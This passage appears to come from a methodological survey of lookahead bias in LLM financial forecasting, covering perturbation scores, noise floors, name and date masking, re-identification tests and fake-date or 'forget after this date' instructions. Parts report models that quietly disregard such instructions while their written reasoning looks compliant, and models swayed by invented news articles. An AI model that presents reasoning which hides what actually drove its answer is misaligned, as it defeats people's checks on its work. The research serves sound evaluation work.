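An agent that chooses at random between "buy", "sell" and "hold" has the lowest expected PC, one third, when all three are equally likely. If it instead picks "buy" 90% of the time and "sell" 10% of the time, its expected PC is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. This matches FinMem's score, although the agent uses neither memory nor its input. A PC score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how often the agent gave each answer.

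Five of FactFin's six PC scores are below one third. Two random choices with fixed odds cannot agree less often than that on average, so a score reliably below one third means the program tends to switch its decision when its data change. This is desirable only if nearly every alteration should change the decision. The best possible PC is the share of cases in which the decision should stay the same, and that share may be high when the alteration is random noise in prices.

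Chance can also make an agent look more responsive than it is. The noise floor is how often a prediction changes when a researcher runs the same unaltered input again. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured it on 500 forecasting questions with a 7-billion-parameter model, taking the median of five sampled answers each time. A second run changed the probability by 0.06 on average and moved 12% of forecasts across the 50% line.

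Newer models also change their forecasts when nothing in the test has changed. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) repeated stock forecasts without changing anything, and 17% of the forecasts that opposed the direction they were testing reversed. Across all decisions (up, down or no call), 18% changed when the system made a single forecast and 9% when it took the median of eight. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three models' conclusions differed between two runs on identical data in 12%, 15% and 20% of cases.

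Other set-ups are much more stable. In *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), trading agents ran on a local model with all randomness switched off, and identical prompts produced identical replies in over 99.8% of calls, even weeks apart. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made each of 6,075 forecasts three times, and about 96% of the variance came from differences between forecasts, not between repetitions of the same forecast. Researchers therefore have to measure the noise floor for each agent and cannot use a figure from another study.

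If 18% of an agent's decisions changed on a plain re-run, its PC could hardly exceed 0.82. A score like FinMem's would then mean that the alterations had no effect at all. Let n be the noise floor, and suppose that recalled answers are as unstable as the others. The formula becomes

$$r = \frac{\text{PC} - k}{1 - n - k}.$$

In the example with a PC of 0.82 and a k of 0.70, accounting for a noise floor of 10% raises the estimate of r from 0.40 to 0.60, so ignoring noise can make recall look less common than it is.

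Editing a prompt can change a forecast even when the edit should not matter, and re-running the original prompt does not measure this effect. *Robustness is Important* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on predictions from tables of numbers and made irrelevant changes, such as renaming the variables. The predictions shifted by up to 82% when the model learned the task from examples in the prompt, and by up to 24% when it had been fine-tuned.

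Relevant but neutral news can also change forecasts. When Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles on each question's topic, 17–32% of forecasts crossed the 50% line, depending on the model and the direction. Researchers should therefore compare the forecast from an altered report with forecasts from both the original and a version with a neutral change of similar size.

### Limits of the confidence and probability scores

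Confidence invariance (CI) covers only the predictions that stayed the same, which can make it misleading. If an agent reverses nine of ten forecasts after an alteration and keeps the tenth with the same confidence, its CI is 1. Li and colleagues associate this value with insensitivity to the input, although the agent responded in nearly every case. If it had reversed all ten, CI would be undefined.

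The score also depends on how the model tends to state its confidence. A model that always gives 80% has a CI of 1 whatever it reads. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that directly stated confidence tends to cluster at a few values. In Jhang's main experiments, 25–42% of directly stated probabilities were at most 5% or at least 95%. A forecast already at 100% cannot rise after good news.

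Changing the question can make the same model look more responsive. When Jhang asked Qwen3-8B for five weighted estimates instead of one, the share of supporting sentences that left its probability unchanged fell from 23% to 5%, but the share that moved it the wrong way rose from 14% to 34%. Across all the added sentences, the share that moved it the right way stayed at 66%. CI would count movement in either direction as responsiveness because it ignores direction, as do PC and the input dependency score (IDS).

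Another problem with IDS is that it has no upper limit. If an agent gives Corvane's shares an 80% chance of rising after the profit report and a 1% chance after the loss report, the divergence is 3.19. If the second probability is zero, the divergence is infinite. An agent that changed its forecast from 80% to 1% for one alteration and ignored nine others would have an average IDS of 0.32, higher than FinMem's 0.28. Researchers could instead use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two and cannot exceed 0.69.

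The result also depends on where the probabilities come from. A researcher can ask the model for them, read them from the model's output layer, or count how often it gives each answer over many runs. These methods can give very different values. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer explained only 4.9% of the variation in the confidence it stated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of measurement can change whether the stated confidence or the word probabilities look better, even for the same answers.

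Yuan and colleagues tried both stated and internal probabilities and found neither reliable. They note that internal probabilities are highly sensitive to prompt length, so an altered report could raise IDS just by being longer than the original. Random variation also raises IDS, because a divergence is never negative, so small differences between runs cannot cancel out. Computing IDS between two runs on the same unaltered report shows how much of the score is noise.

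Selecting programs by these scores, as FactFin does, makes the scores weaker evidence. Suppose 100 programs all decide at random with equal chances, and a search tests each on 50 altered scenarios and keeps the one with the lowest PC. The winner would score about 0.17 on average, although its true PC is one third. Testing it on new scenarios would remove the effect of luck. But the search also favors programs that react to irrelevant details, and new scenarios of the same type would not expose that. A better test would use a different type of alteration, together with neutral changes that should not change the decision.

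### Dependence on the input and credulity

A changed forecast shows that the input can influence the model, but not that the model weighed the evidence, because a model that treats everything in its input as true will also change its forecast.

Zhang and Stadie tested this by adding one invented news article to the genuine ones a forecasting system received. Of the forecasts that had contradicted the article, 82% of those about stocks and 74% of those about prediction-market questions switched to agree with it. Recall could not have affected the forecasts, since every model answered "unknown" to each of roughly 20 questions about events from the period.

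Part of the effect came from adding any article at all. A genuine article in the same position changed 22% of stock decisions and 17% of prediction-market decisions. The invented articles changed 64% and 52%, so most of their effect came from what they claimed. Lu and Zhang found the same pattern in smaller models, on questions from after the models' cutoffs. The share of eligible forecasts that crossed the 50% line was 41 to 54 percentage points higher with five invented articles than with five balanced ones.

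These systems depended strongly on their input but did not forecast better as a result. On the stock questions in Zhang and Stadie's study, accuracy was 48% without the invented article and 52% with it, a difference well within chance. Accuracy rose from 46% to 86% when the article happened to point in the right direction, and fell from 50% to 15% when it pointed in the wrong one. In both cases, the forecasts would score as highly responsive on measures such as PC and IDS.

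In an altered-past test, the researcher wants the model to accept the false report, so credulity is not necessarily a mistake. The model may also be unable to check the report. When Zhang and Stadie showed four models single articles and asked whether they were fabricated, the models said yes for 98% of the invented articles but also for 46% of the genuine ones. A model that remembers Corvane's record profit and rejects the loss report as false would fail the test, although the same scepticism would be useful in ordinary work.

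Researchers can test whether a model weighs evidence by varying the strength of the evidence as well as its direction. Jhang presented the same sentence either as something learned or as something that "someone said". Calling it hearsay reduced the average movement in the expected direction by only 11–24% in the three main models, and part of this reduction came from more forecasts moving the wrong way. No agreed figure exists for how much to discount hearsay, but a model that hardly distinguishes it from fact would probably follow a weak report about Corvane almost as readily as a strong one.

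The model's written explanation only partly shows what influenced its forecast. When Sarfati and colleagues inserted a misleading article, the model adopted it and openly cited it on 81% of 489 questions. But when removing a real article shifted the forecast by more than 0.05, the written reasoning showed no change in 23% of cases. Readers can therefore often see that an article influenced the forecast, but they cannot assume the forecast came from memory just because the explanation does not mention an article.

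### Controls for an altered-past test

A sound test needs repeated runs, a neutral change, an alteration that should move the forecast in a known direction, and a comparison with events the model cannot recall. The table gives invented results for such a test on many reports like Corvane's. Each figure is the share of forecasts that differ from the original forecast.

| Version of the report | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
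|---|---|---|
| Same report, run again | 8% | 8% |
| Neutral change, such as a new office address | 12% | 12% |
| Profit changed to a loss | 30% | 66% |

Compared with the neutral change, the loss report changes an extra 18% of forecasts before the cutoff and an extra 54% after it, so the agent responds a third as often when it may remember the event. With the neutral change's 12% as n, the formula gives an r of two thirds. Without the right-hand column, the researcher could not tell whether the 30% was low because of recall or because the agent reacts weakly to any earnings report.

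Repeated runs also let the researcher average out noise before comparing versions, which is why the median of eight forecasts was steadier than a single forecast in Zhang and Stadie's study. She should give every version the same number of runs, because a version with fewer runs would show more changes from noise alone.

For the direction, Jhang's design is useful because it pairs evidence for a statement with evidence against it. If $p_S$ is the probability after the supporting sentence and $p_W$ the probability after the opposing one, the average movement in the right direction is

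$$s = \frac{p_S - p_W}{2}.$$

Comparing the forecasts for two altered reports cancels out the original forecast, so it does not matter whether the original came from memory. For Corvane, the researcher could write one report with an even larger profit and another with a loss, and check that the model gives a higher chance of a rise for the first.

The researcher also needs evidence that readers agree on the direction. When Jhang judged 20 sentences without seeing their labels, he agreed with 17 of the labels, found no effect in two sentences, and read one the opposite way. Earnings reports are more ambiguous than everyday scenes, so several people should rate each altered report before the test, and the researcher should drop any they disagree on.

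The events before and after the cutoff must also be equally prominent. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. When the paper groups events by trading volume, the prominent ones are no harder to forecast than the obscure ones before the cutoff but harder after it, which suggests that recall helped with the prominent ones. This difference is not visible in the overall scores, which were within 0.03 of each other before and after the cutoff for every Claude model tested. Li and colleagues chose dates with significant market events, so a fair comparison for their agents would need equally significant events from after October 2023.

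## Hiding names and dates from the model

With masking, the researcher keeps Corvane's record profit, so there is no need to guess how a forecast should change if the profit became a loss. The researcher replaces only the details that might prompt the model to recall March 2022, so the report says that "FIRM_1" made a record profit in "YEAR_1". MemoReason, by contrast, used invented figures as well as invented names in its documents.

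### Comparing named and masked runs

The researcher gives the model each report twice, once with the real names and dates and once without them, and compares its accuracy on the two versions over many past events.

- If the named reports produce better forecasts, the model may be recalling outcomes. But the name may also have supplied useful background, or the mask may have made the text harder to understand.
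- If the masked reports produce better forecasts, the names were probably misleading the model.
- If accuracy is the same, the model may have no memory of the outcomes, or it may have one and not use it. It may also have recognised the firms despite the mask. And a gain from recall may have cancelled out a loss from being misled.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues set two conditions for trusting a masked run. Masking must make the task future-invariant, and the model must beat a simple baseline, such as guessing. If it does no better than guessing, the model may lack skill, or the mask may have removed information needed for the task. Even a good result may show only that the model forecasts well for unknown firms, not what it would have forecast for Corvane in 2022.

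### What masks leave visible

In a trading test from their paper on parametric look-ahead bias, *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li and colleagues replaced "TSLA" with "[ticker 1]" and "Tesla" with "[company 1]" but left the date in the prompt. A model that remembers how the market moved after that date can still use this knowledge, even if it doesn't recognize the company.

News text can identify a company even when its name is hidden. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced company names in headlines with "Blahblahblah". They also masked up to 20 products and services per company, which they found in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. In one example, their program hid "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left "Halo Infinite", the title of a Microsoft game. In another, it hid AMD's name in a headline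 about merger talks but left Xilinx, the other company.

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, used the same database to mask names such as "iPhone" and "Tim Cook" for their trading system, BlindTrade. Between January and August 2025, BlindTrade had a Sharpe ratio of 1.40, compared with 0.64 for a fund tracking the S&P 500. To check that its predictions were legitimate, Jeon and Lee shuffled its scores among the stocks, and the size of the rank correlation between scores and later returns fell from 0.015 to 0.0004. This shows that the scores contained some information about returns, but not whether it came from reasoning or memory, because shuffling would destroy both kinds. Jeon and Lee acknowledge that neither the mask nor this check rules out every leak.

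*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) replaces identifying details with similar ones from another text, rather than with placeholders, so that a model assessing Boeing's 2018 annual report would not recall the later 737 MAX scandal. This keeps more detail than a summary would but distorts the meaning somewhat.

The most thorough of these text masks is entity neutering, developed by Engelberg and colleagues. One language model replaces the identifying details, and a second tries to name the firm and the date. If the second model succeeds, the first paraphrases the text and the second tries again. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that runs this cycle up to three times.

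### Recognising masked companies

A re-identification test asks a model to name the company or date behind a masked text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls and gave them to GPT-4o. In one statement, placeholders replaced all names, numbers, places and dates, but the text still mentioned wholesale backlogs, a retail division, design centres and a change in the tax laws. GPT-4o correctly identified the company as the furniture company Ethan Allen and the date as the first quarter of 2018. The business details narrow down the company, and the tax change narrows down the date.

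| Calls from 2006 to September 2023 | Company identified (%) | Year identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Meta | 100.0 | 73.5 |
| Microsoft | 100.0 | 61.6 |
| Large companies | 65.8 | 44.7 |
| Medium-sized companies | 40.8 | 39.9 |
| Small companies | 30.9 | 33.3 |

For Apple, GPT-4o also got the quarter and year right in 93.2% of calls, compared with 2.0% for Meta and 1.4% for Microsoft. The low figures are weak evidence that the model couldn't date the calls. It had the right year for 73.5% of Meta's calls, so guessing the quarter at random would have given about 18%. Meta's score is so far below this that it suggests a systematic mismatch, perhaps between the quarter a call reports on and the quarter in which it takes place. For Apple, these two quarters have the same number, because its first fiscal quarter ends in December and it reports the results in January.

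Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that successful identification proves the task is not future-invariant. But by their own definition, later knowledge would also have to change the answer, and identification alone doesn't show that it does. A person who follows the furniture industry might recognise Ethan Allen without knowing what its shares did next. Identification does show that the model could still draw on whatever it remembers about the outcome, despite the masking.

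Shorter texts are harder to identify. When shown one masked headline at a time about the largest tenth of companies, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time. Always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%, while a random guess, the baseline Lopez-Lira and colleagues use, would have scored 1.4%.

GPT-4o also reduced each headline to one sentence of economic logic and then masked that sentence. "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" became a statement that a firm might gain revenue from a new consumer base. GPT-4o still named the right company for 46.3% of the sentences about Apple, but for only 0.6% of those about Nvidia, so it may tend to guess Apple. The rate for Apple was nearly as high for news after the training cutoff (39.2%), so recognising a company does not require having seen the news in training. The model almost never identified the exact date.

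Wu and colleagues report a much lower identification rate for neutered calls. GPT-4o-mini identified the company in 9.0% of them, compared with 66.9% of calls masked by an ordinary name-recognition program. However, neutering rewrites a text for up to three rounds until a language model fails to identify it, so a low rate on a similar test is partly a result of the method. GPT-4o-mini is also weaker than GPT-4o. Because the re-identification rate depends on the model used to test it, that model should be at least as capable as the forecaster.

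### Four levels of masking in a trading benchmark

Numbers contain fewer clues than news. In May 2026, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, introduced KTD-FIN, a benchmark in which agents trade the 300 stocks of China's CSI300 index using only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. It has four levels of masking:

- "bright", with real tickers and dates;
- "stock-blind", with aliases such as "asset_0042" and real dates;
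- "date-blind", with real tickers and day numbers;
- "blinded", with aliases and day numbers.

The agent can look up data through tools, so the software translates aliases into real tickers in each request and then masks the reply. Each alias stays the same throughout a run but changes between runs.

In the re-identification test, Zhu and colleagues gave each of ten models 200 masked cases containing the information an agent would see. The best model's first guess at the ticker was right 3.0% of the time, and no model both included the right ticker in its five guesses and placed the date within seven trading days in more than 1.5% of cases. Zhu and colleagues call the remaining leakage negligible, but 3.0% is ten times the rate for random guessing, and GLM-5.1 placed the date within seven trading days in 16.0% of cases, compared with 1.9% by chance. An agent that can place the date may remember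 whether the whole market rose afterwards, even if it cannot identify a single stock. An agent also sees the same aliases day after day, so it has more information than a single case provides.

Zhu and colleagues report that one model, Step-3.5-Flash, made no trades in any of the 25 test cells once the tickers were hidden. They say the model received the same price data with real and hidden tickers, but their detailed results show that the blinded model stopped trading only in "memory-only" mode, where it received a list of stocks and its account details but no prices. An agent given only aliases has no basis for preferring one stock to another, so holding cash is sensible. The more informative result is that the model did trade when given real tickers without prices, though its median return was −0.16%.

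Agents with access to price data kept trading when blinded, and some traded more.

| Model | Median return, bright (%) | Median return, blinded (%) | Yearly turnover, bright | Yearly turnover, blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.15 | −1.43 | 26.7 | 29.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −2.97 | −4.07 | 31.3 | 33.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.40 | −1.44 | 21.4 | 73.5 |

All three models did worse without names and dates, as they would if memory had helped them. For Claude, trading costs are a simpler explanation. Turnover is the total of all changes in portfolio weights, scaled to a year. Over a test window of about 43 trading days, Claude's extra turnover was roughly nine times the value of its portfolio. At an average cost of 0.1% per trade, that would account for about 0.9 points of the 1.04-point drop in its return. Costs explain very little of the drop for the other two models.

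The agents' written reasons changed more clearly. With real tickers, Step-3.5-Flash justified buying Kweichow Moutai by calling it a "liquor leader", although the benchmark supplies no information about what companies make. When blinded, it cited only figures such as recent returns and volatility. It still mentioned industries when only the date was hidden, so the ticker seems to be the stronger cue. These examples show that the model used parametric memory, but they do not show hindsight, because any Chinese investor in 2024 knew that Moutai makes liquor.

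### Named and blind runs in rta-bench-1

Wang's benchmark rta-bench-1 compares named runs with blind ones. Blind runs replace tickers with aliases and dates with day numbers, and rescale each share price to start at 100. They also rescale dollar amounts in headlines, so a price target stays the same percentage above or below the current price. In a separate comparison, removing the headlines made no measurable difference to returns.

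Wang compared 43 pairs of runs with the same model, period and random seed, where one run showed names and the other hid them. The runs with names returned 1.3 percentage points more on average. Their market beta, which measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, was 0.21 higher on average and higher in 38 of the 43 pairs. Seeing names therefore increased the agents' exposure to the market, but there was no sign that it helped them pick better stocks.

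The small average difference in return hides large differences in opposite directions. These are the averages of the six pairs that Wang lists for GPT-5.6 Luna in each period:

| Period | Market return (%) | Return, blind (%) | Return, named (%) | Beta, blind | Beta, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, crash and rebound | +17.2 | +0.9 | +14.4 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 2022, falling market | −18.6 | −3.7 | −9.7 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
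| 2026, rising market | +12.1 | +7.8 | +9.1 | 0.35 | 0.73 |

An agent that acted on its memory of 2022 would have held fewer stocks that year. GPT-5.6 Luna instead held more when names and dates were visible than when they were hidden, and it lost more. A researcher who had only the 2020 figures could easily have mistaken the effect of greater market exposure for recall.

A separate memory probe showed that the model did recall stock moves from 2022. Wang gave it no data and asked how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves in 2022 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80), and it got the direction right 75% of the time. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25 (−0.05 to 0.55). The 2022 correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

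Wang also asked GPT-5.6 Luna to forecast 20-day moves from the same data with and without names. Wang scored the forecasts by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen riser higher than a randomly chosen faller. Adding names lowered this area by 0.047, so the model apparently did not use memorized information, though Wang cautions that this may not hold for other questions.

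Wang acknowledges that some clues remain in the blind runs, and the 2020 crash is an obvious one. A market that loses a third of its value in 23 trading days is easy to recognise without a date. If the blind agents recognised it too, the comparison understates the effect of memory in that period.

### Names as a distraction

Glasserman and Lin found that masking can even improve a backtest. They asked GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, whether headlines were good or bad news for a company. They then simulated buying the stocks with good news and betting against those with bad news, holding each position for about a day. For headlines from January 2015 to September 2021, trading on the masked versions earned more than trading on the originals in both of their news collections, most clearly for large companies.

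Glasserman and Lin use the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow", which is neither good nor bad news, to show how a company's name can affect a model's judgment. A model that recalls the disappointing results might call the headline bad, which would raise the backtest's returns. A model that only knows that Google generally did well in 2019 might call it good, which would lower them. They call this second effect distraction. They argue that recalling the short-term reaction can only raise returns, so if headlines with company names did worse overall than those without, distraction must have outweighed recall.

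The argument assumes that the model recalls outcomes correctly, but a false memory of how Google's shares moved would also lower returns. GPT-3.5 was also much weaker than current models. Still, the result gives a reason not to treat the gap between named and masked runs as a measure of recall, because a large gain from recall and an equally large loss from distraction would produce a gap of zero.

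After the cutoff, from October 2021 to December 2022, the difference was no longer statistically significant overall, though borderline for larger companies. Glasserman and Lin infer that most of the distraction came from knowledge of the future. That is plausible, but the later period covers only 15 months, compared with 81 before the cutoff, so a similar effect would have been harder to detect.

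### The cost of removing background knowledge

Masking also removes knowledge that an analyst could properly have used at the time. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs, which suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may be a sign of cost discipline at a profitable technology company. After masking, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", and no reader could tell them apart.

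Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe the same trade-off. A report that "a company" saw weak demand has too little detail to support a forecast. Specifying that it was a smartphone maker with weak demand in China in late 2018 adds enough detail, but also points to Apple.

According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues' summary, Engelberg and colleagues found that masked text had similar sentiment to the original and predicted returns about as well. If so, masking removes little useful information, and memory added little to the original results. Engelberg and colleagues treat the difference between the original and masked results as an upper limit on lookahead bias.

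Wu and colleagues tested this interpretation on 2,488 earnings calls from after GPT-4o-mini's October 2023 cutoff, where the model was unlikely to know the outcomes. The model rated how likely each company was to have its credit rating downgraded within a year, based on the original call and on two masked versions. An increase of one standard deviation in the rating from the original text was associated with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade. The corresponding figures for the masked versions were 4.7 points with the name-recognition program and 4.9 with neutering. When a regression included both an original and a masked rating, the masked rating added no detectable predictive power.

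They describe the loss with a simple equation. Let R be the rating from the original text and A the rating from the masked text, both scaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Then

$$A = \rho R + u,$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two ratings and u is the part of the masked rating unrelated to the original. If the masked rating contains no useful information of its own, it explains only $\rho^2$ as much of the variation in outcomes. The estimated ρ was about 0.90 for both masks, which gives 81%. A high correlation between original and masked ratings can therefore still mean a noticeable loss.

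Part of the loss occurred because the model cited different passages as evidence. The larger part, about 59%, occurred because it judged the same passages differently once the names and numbers were gone. Restoring either the numbers or the names of people and organisations recovered more of the lost accuracy than restoring places did, but neither recovered all of it.

Wu and colleagues also looked for signs of recall in forecasts from the year before the cutoff. If the model had recalled downgrades, its ratings should have predicted them better in that year than later, but they did not. Many of those 12-month forecasts ran past the cutoff, so the model could not have known every outcome, but three-month forecasts gave the same result. Credit downgrades are less widely reported than share prices, so the model may remember less about them.

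These results show that the difference between named and masked accuracy is not a reliable upper limit on lookahead bias. Lost information makes it too large, while distraction and recognised companies make it too small. Repeating the comparison after the cutoff allows a researcher to subtract the part unrelated to remembered outcomes. With invented figures for reports like Corvane's:

| | Named | Masked | Difference |
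|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the cutoff | 64% | 55% | 9 points |
| Accuracy after the cutoff | 57% | 53% | 4 points |

After the cutoff, names add 4 points even though the model cannot recall any outcomes, probably because they let it use background knowledge. If background knowledge is equally useful before the cutoff, it accounts for 4 of the 9 points that names add there, and knowledge of what happened next accounts for the other 5. Those 5 points are a net effect, because knowing what happened next can also distract the model. They leave out any outcome the model recalled despite the mask, which would have raised the masked score of 55% as well as the unmasked score of 64%.

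## False dates and instructions to forget

The researcher can replace the date of Corvane's report with a false one instead of hiding it. If the report is dated March 3, 2030, the model still has all the evidence, but it remembers no outcome for the following day. She can also keep the real date and instruct the model to ignore everything it knows from after March 3, 2022. In both cases, a forecast based only on the report should stay the same.

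### Fake date tests

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev apply the false date to forecasts of the US economy. Each of their prompts gives a few current figures and asks for a forecast one year ahead. It also sets a limit, a date after which the model must not use any knowledge except those figures. One pair of prompts looks like this:

| | Real date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date | May 15, 2005 | February 15, 2030 |
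| Lower bound of the Federal Reserve's interest rate | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Latest growth figure | 3.6%, first quarter of 2005 | 3.6%, fourth quarter of 2029 |
| Latest inflation figure | 3.5%, April 2005 | 3.5%, January 2030 |
| Date to forecast | May 15, 2006 | February 15, 2031 |
| Limit in test I | May 15, 2002 | May 15, 2002 |
| Limit in test II | May 15, 2005 | May 15, 2005 |

In fake date test I, a model that obeys the limit can use only the figures and general economics, which are the same for both prompts, so its forecasts should have the same distribution. If the model draws on its memory of 2005 and 2006, the forecasts will differ, because it has no such memory of 2030.

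Fake date test II moves the limit up to the real forecast date, so the model may use whatever an economist knew in May 2005. The test is also meant to detect context bias, the advantage a model has on old dates because it knows the background, such as policy debates and the state of the banks, even if it never recalls an outcome.

Both tests belong to a wider family of prompt-sensitivity tests. The researcher writes K prompts that differ only in something that should not matter, such as the wording, and samples N forecasts from each. With s as a summary of each set of forecasts (its mean, say, or its whole distribution) and h as a measure of how much the summaries differ, an unbiased forecaster should satisfy

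$$\lim_{N\to\infty} h\big(s(y^1_1,\dots,y^1_N),\,\dots,\,s(y^K_1,\dots,y^K_N)\big) = 0.$$

Eliseev and Seleznev develop only the two date tests in detail. They ran them on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, using figures from 80 quarters between May 2005 and February 2025. For each quarter, every model made 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the fake one for each of three variables: interest rates, inflation and growth. All three models failed both tests on all three variables. In test I, the largest p-value was 0.008 after a correction for the 80 comparisons. But a model fails if even one quarter shows a clear difference, so failing does not show how large the bias is.

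The gaps between real-date and fake-date forecasts were widest around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. With the real date, the models mostly interpreted these figures as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts for all three variables. When the same figures were dated 2030, their responses focused more on the risk of inflation. Kimi-K2 cited events from after its 2005 limit. DeepSeek often cited none, and its argument would look reasonable without the fake-date forecasts for comparison.

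These failures show that the models used information from after the limit, but not necessarily that they knew the outcome. Most of that information came from between the limit and the forecast date, such as the strains in the financial system before November 2008, which economists already knew about by then. Eliseev and Seleznev read samples of the answers for two dates in test I and found only a few references to anything after the forecast date. The clearest use of hindsight was in test II, where Qwen3 cited the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009 in a forecast dated August 15, 2008.

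A forecast could also change because of the date itself. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the limit at August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the forecast date up to 2035. They tested each model on 15 combinations of figures and variable. The date had a marked effect in none of the 15 for Kimi-K2, three for DeepSeek and seven for Qwen3. In most of these cases the effect was much smaller than the gap between real and fake dates, but for Qwen3 with figures from February 2025 it was about as large. Qwen3's growth forecasts also varied with the month, which is a good reason to change only the year, as in the Corvane example.

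A model can fail test I because it misreads the prompt and treats today's date as the limit. It can also pass while using later knowledge under both dates, for instance if it identifies late 2008 from the figures alone. The three models were all non-reasoning, and they received one strict prompt with very few statistics. Eliseev and Seleznev recommend repeating the checks for every new model and prompt.

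### An artificial cutoff in 2010

Lopez-Lira and colleagues proved that no instruction can recover the forecast a model would have made without later knowledge. They also tested whether such an instruction has any effect. They told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked it for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023, counting an answer as accurate if it fell on the correct side of 2.5%. They put the instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), in the user's question, or in both.

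| Place of the instruction | Accuracy, 1990–2010 (%) | Accuracy, 2011–2023 (%) | Answered, 2011–2023 | Refused, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 97.6 | 98.0 | 50 | 1 |
| User's question only | 98.8 | 66.7 | 18 | 32 |
| Both | 97.6 | 69.2 | 13 | 38 |

The often-quoted result is in the top row, where GPT-4o's accuracy was 97.6% before the artificial cutoff and 98.0% after it, so the model evidently did not follow the instruction. When the instruction was in the user's question, the model refused to answer for most of the later quarters and was much less accurate on the rest, so the placement of an instruction can matter a great deal.

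After GPT-4o's real cutoff in October 2023, its accuracy was 40%. That figure covers six quarters at most (40% would be two out of five), so it is weak evidence by itself. The same authors' tests on share indices are more convincing because they cover thousands of days. When GPT-4o was given no other information, its average error for the daily close of the S&P 500 was 0.61% before the real cutoff and 16.9% after it.

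They repeated the index test with an instruction to use nothing from after the previous day, and the error before the real cutoff rose only to 0.81%. This low error doesn't show that the model ignored the instruction, because a model that followed it could recall the previous day's close and repeat it, which would usually be nearly right. When GPT-4o was given the two previous closes for days after its real cutoff, its error was 0.64%. The direction of the change is more informative, since GPT-4o got it right on 69.6% of days before the cutoff despite the instruction, compared with 54.4% of days after the cutoff when it had the two previous closes.

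### Simulated and true ignorance

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, compared how models forecast when they pretend not to know an outcome and when they really don't know it. They gave nine models yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments and told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. Of these questions, 201 were settled before the earliest of the nine models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest. These add up to 477, the total the paper gives in one place, though it gives 470 in another. If the instruction worked, the models should do equally well on both groups.

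Without the instruction, the average Brier score (lower is better) was about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. The instruction closed 48% of the gap, leaving roughly 0.07. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress.

The later questions were not much harder for people, since early forecasts by the Metaculus community scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one. A comparison between two models is stronger evidence. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fall after GPT-5.1's cutoff but mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's, GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek 0.136. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could know, so memory helped DeepSeek despite the instruction.

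The 52% is harder to interpret than the existence of a gap. Someone who knew nothing from after January 2023 would find questions about 2025 harder than questions about 2023, because they lie further ahead. A model that perfectly followed the instruction to forget would show some gap for the same reason. The human scores don't rule out this explanation, because the Metaculus forecasters were following current news.

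Reasoning did not help the models to obey:

| Models | Gap, direct answer | Gap, step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning free of later events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 0.086 | 0.097 | 98.8 |
| Six other models | 0.064 | 0.067 | 98.2 |

The gap remained even though almost none of the written reasoning mentioned anything from after the artificial cutoff, and it was slightly larger when the models reasoned step by step. Checking the reasoning for forbidden facts will therefore miss most of the leakage. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gap in reasoning models to training that rewards both correct answers and explanations that look compliant, but they did not test this. The difference could also be due to chance, since the comparison was between three models and six, or reasoning models may remember more.

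Some answers openly leaked later knowledge. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited the Turkish and Hungarian ratifications. Li and colleagues also suspect hindsight in a 4% forecast for a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. A sceptic might not count that example, since 4% was a sensible forecast at the time.

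### Questions whose answer depends on a later event

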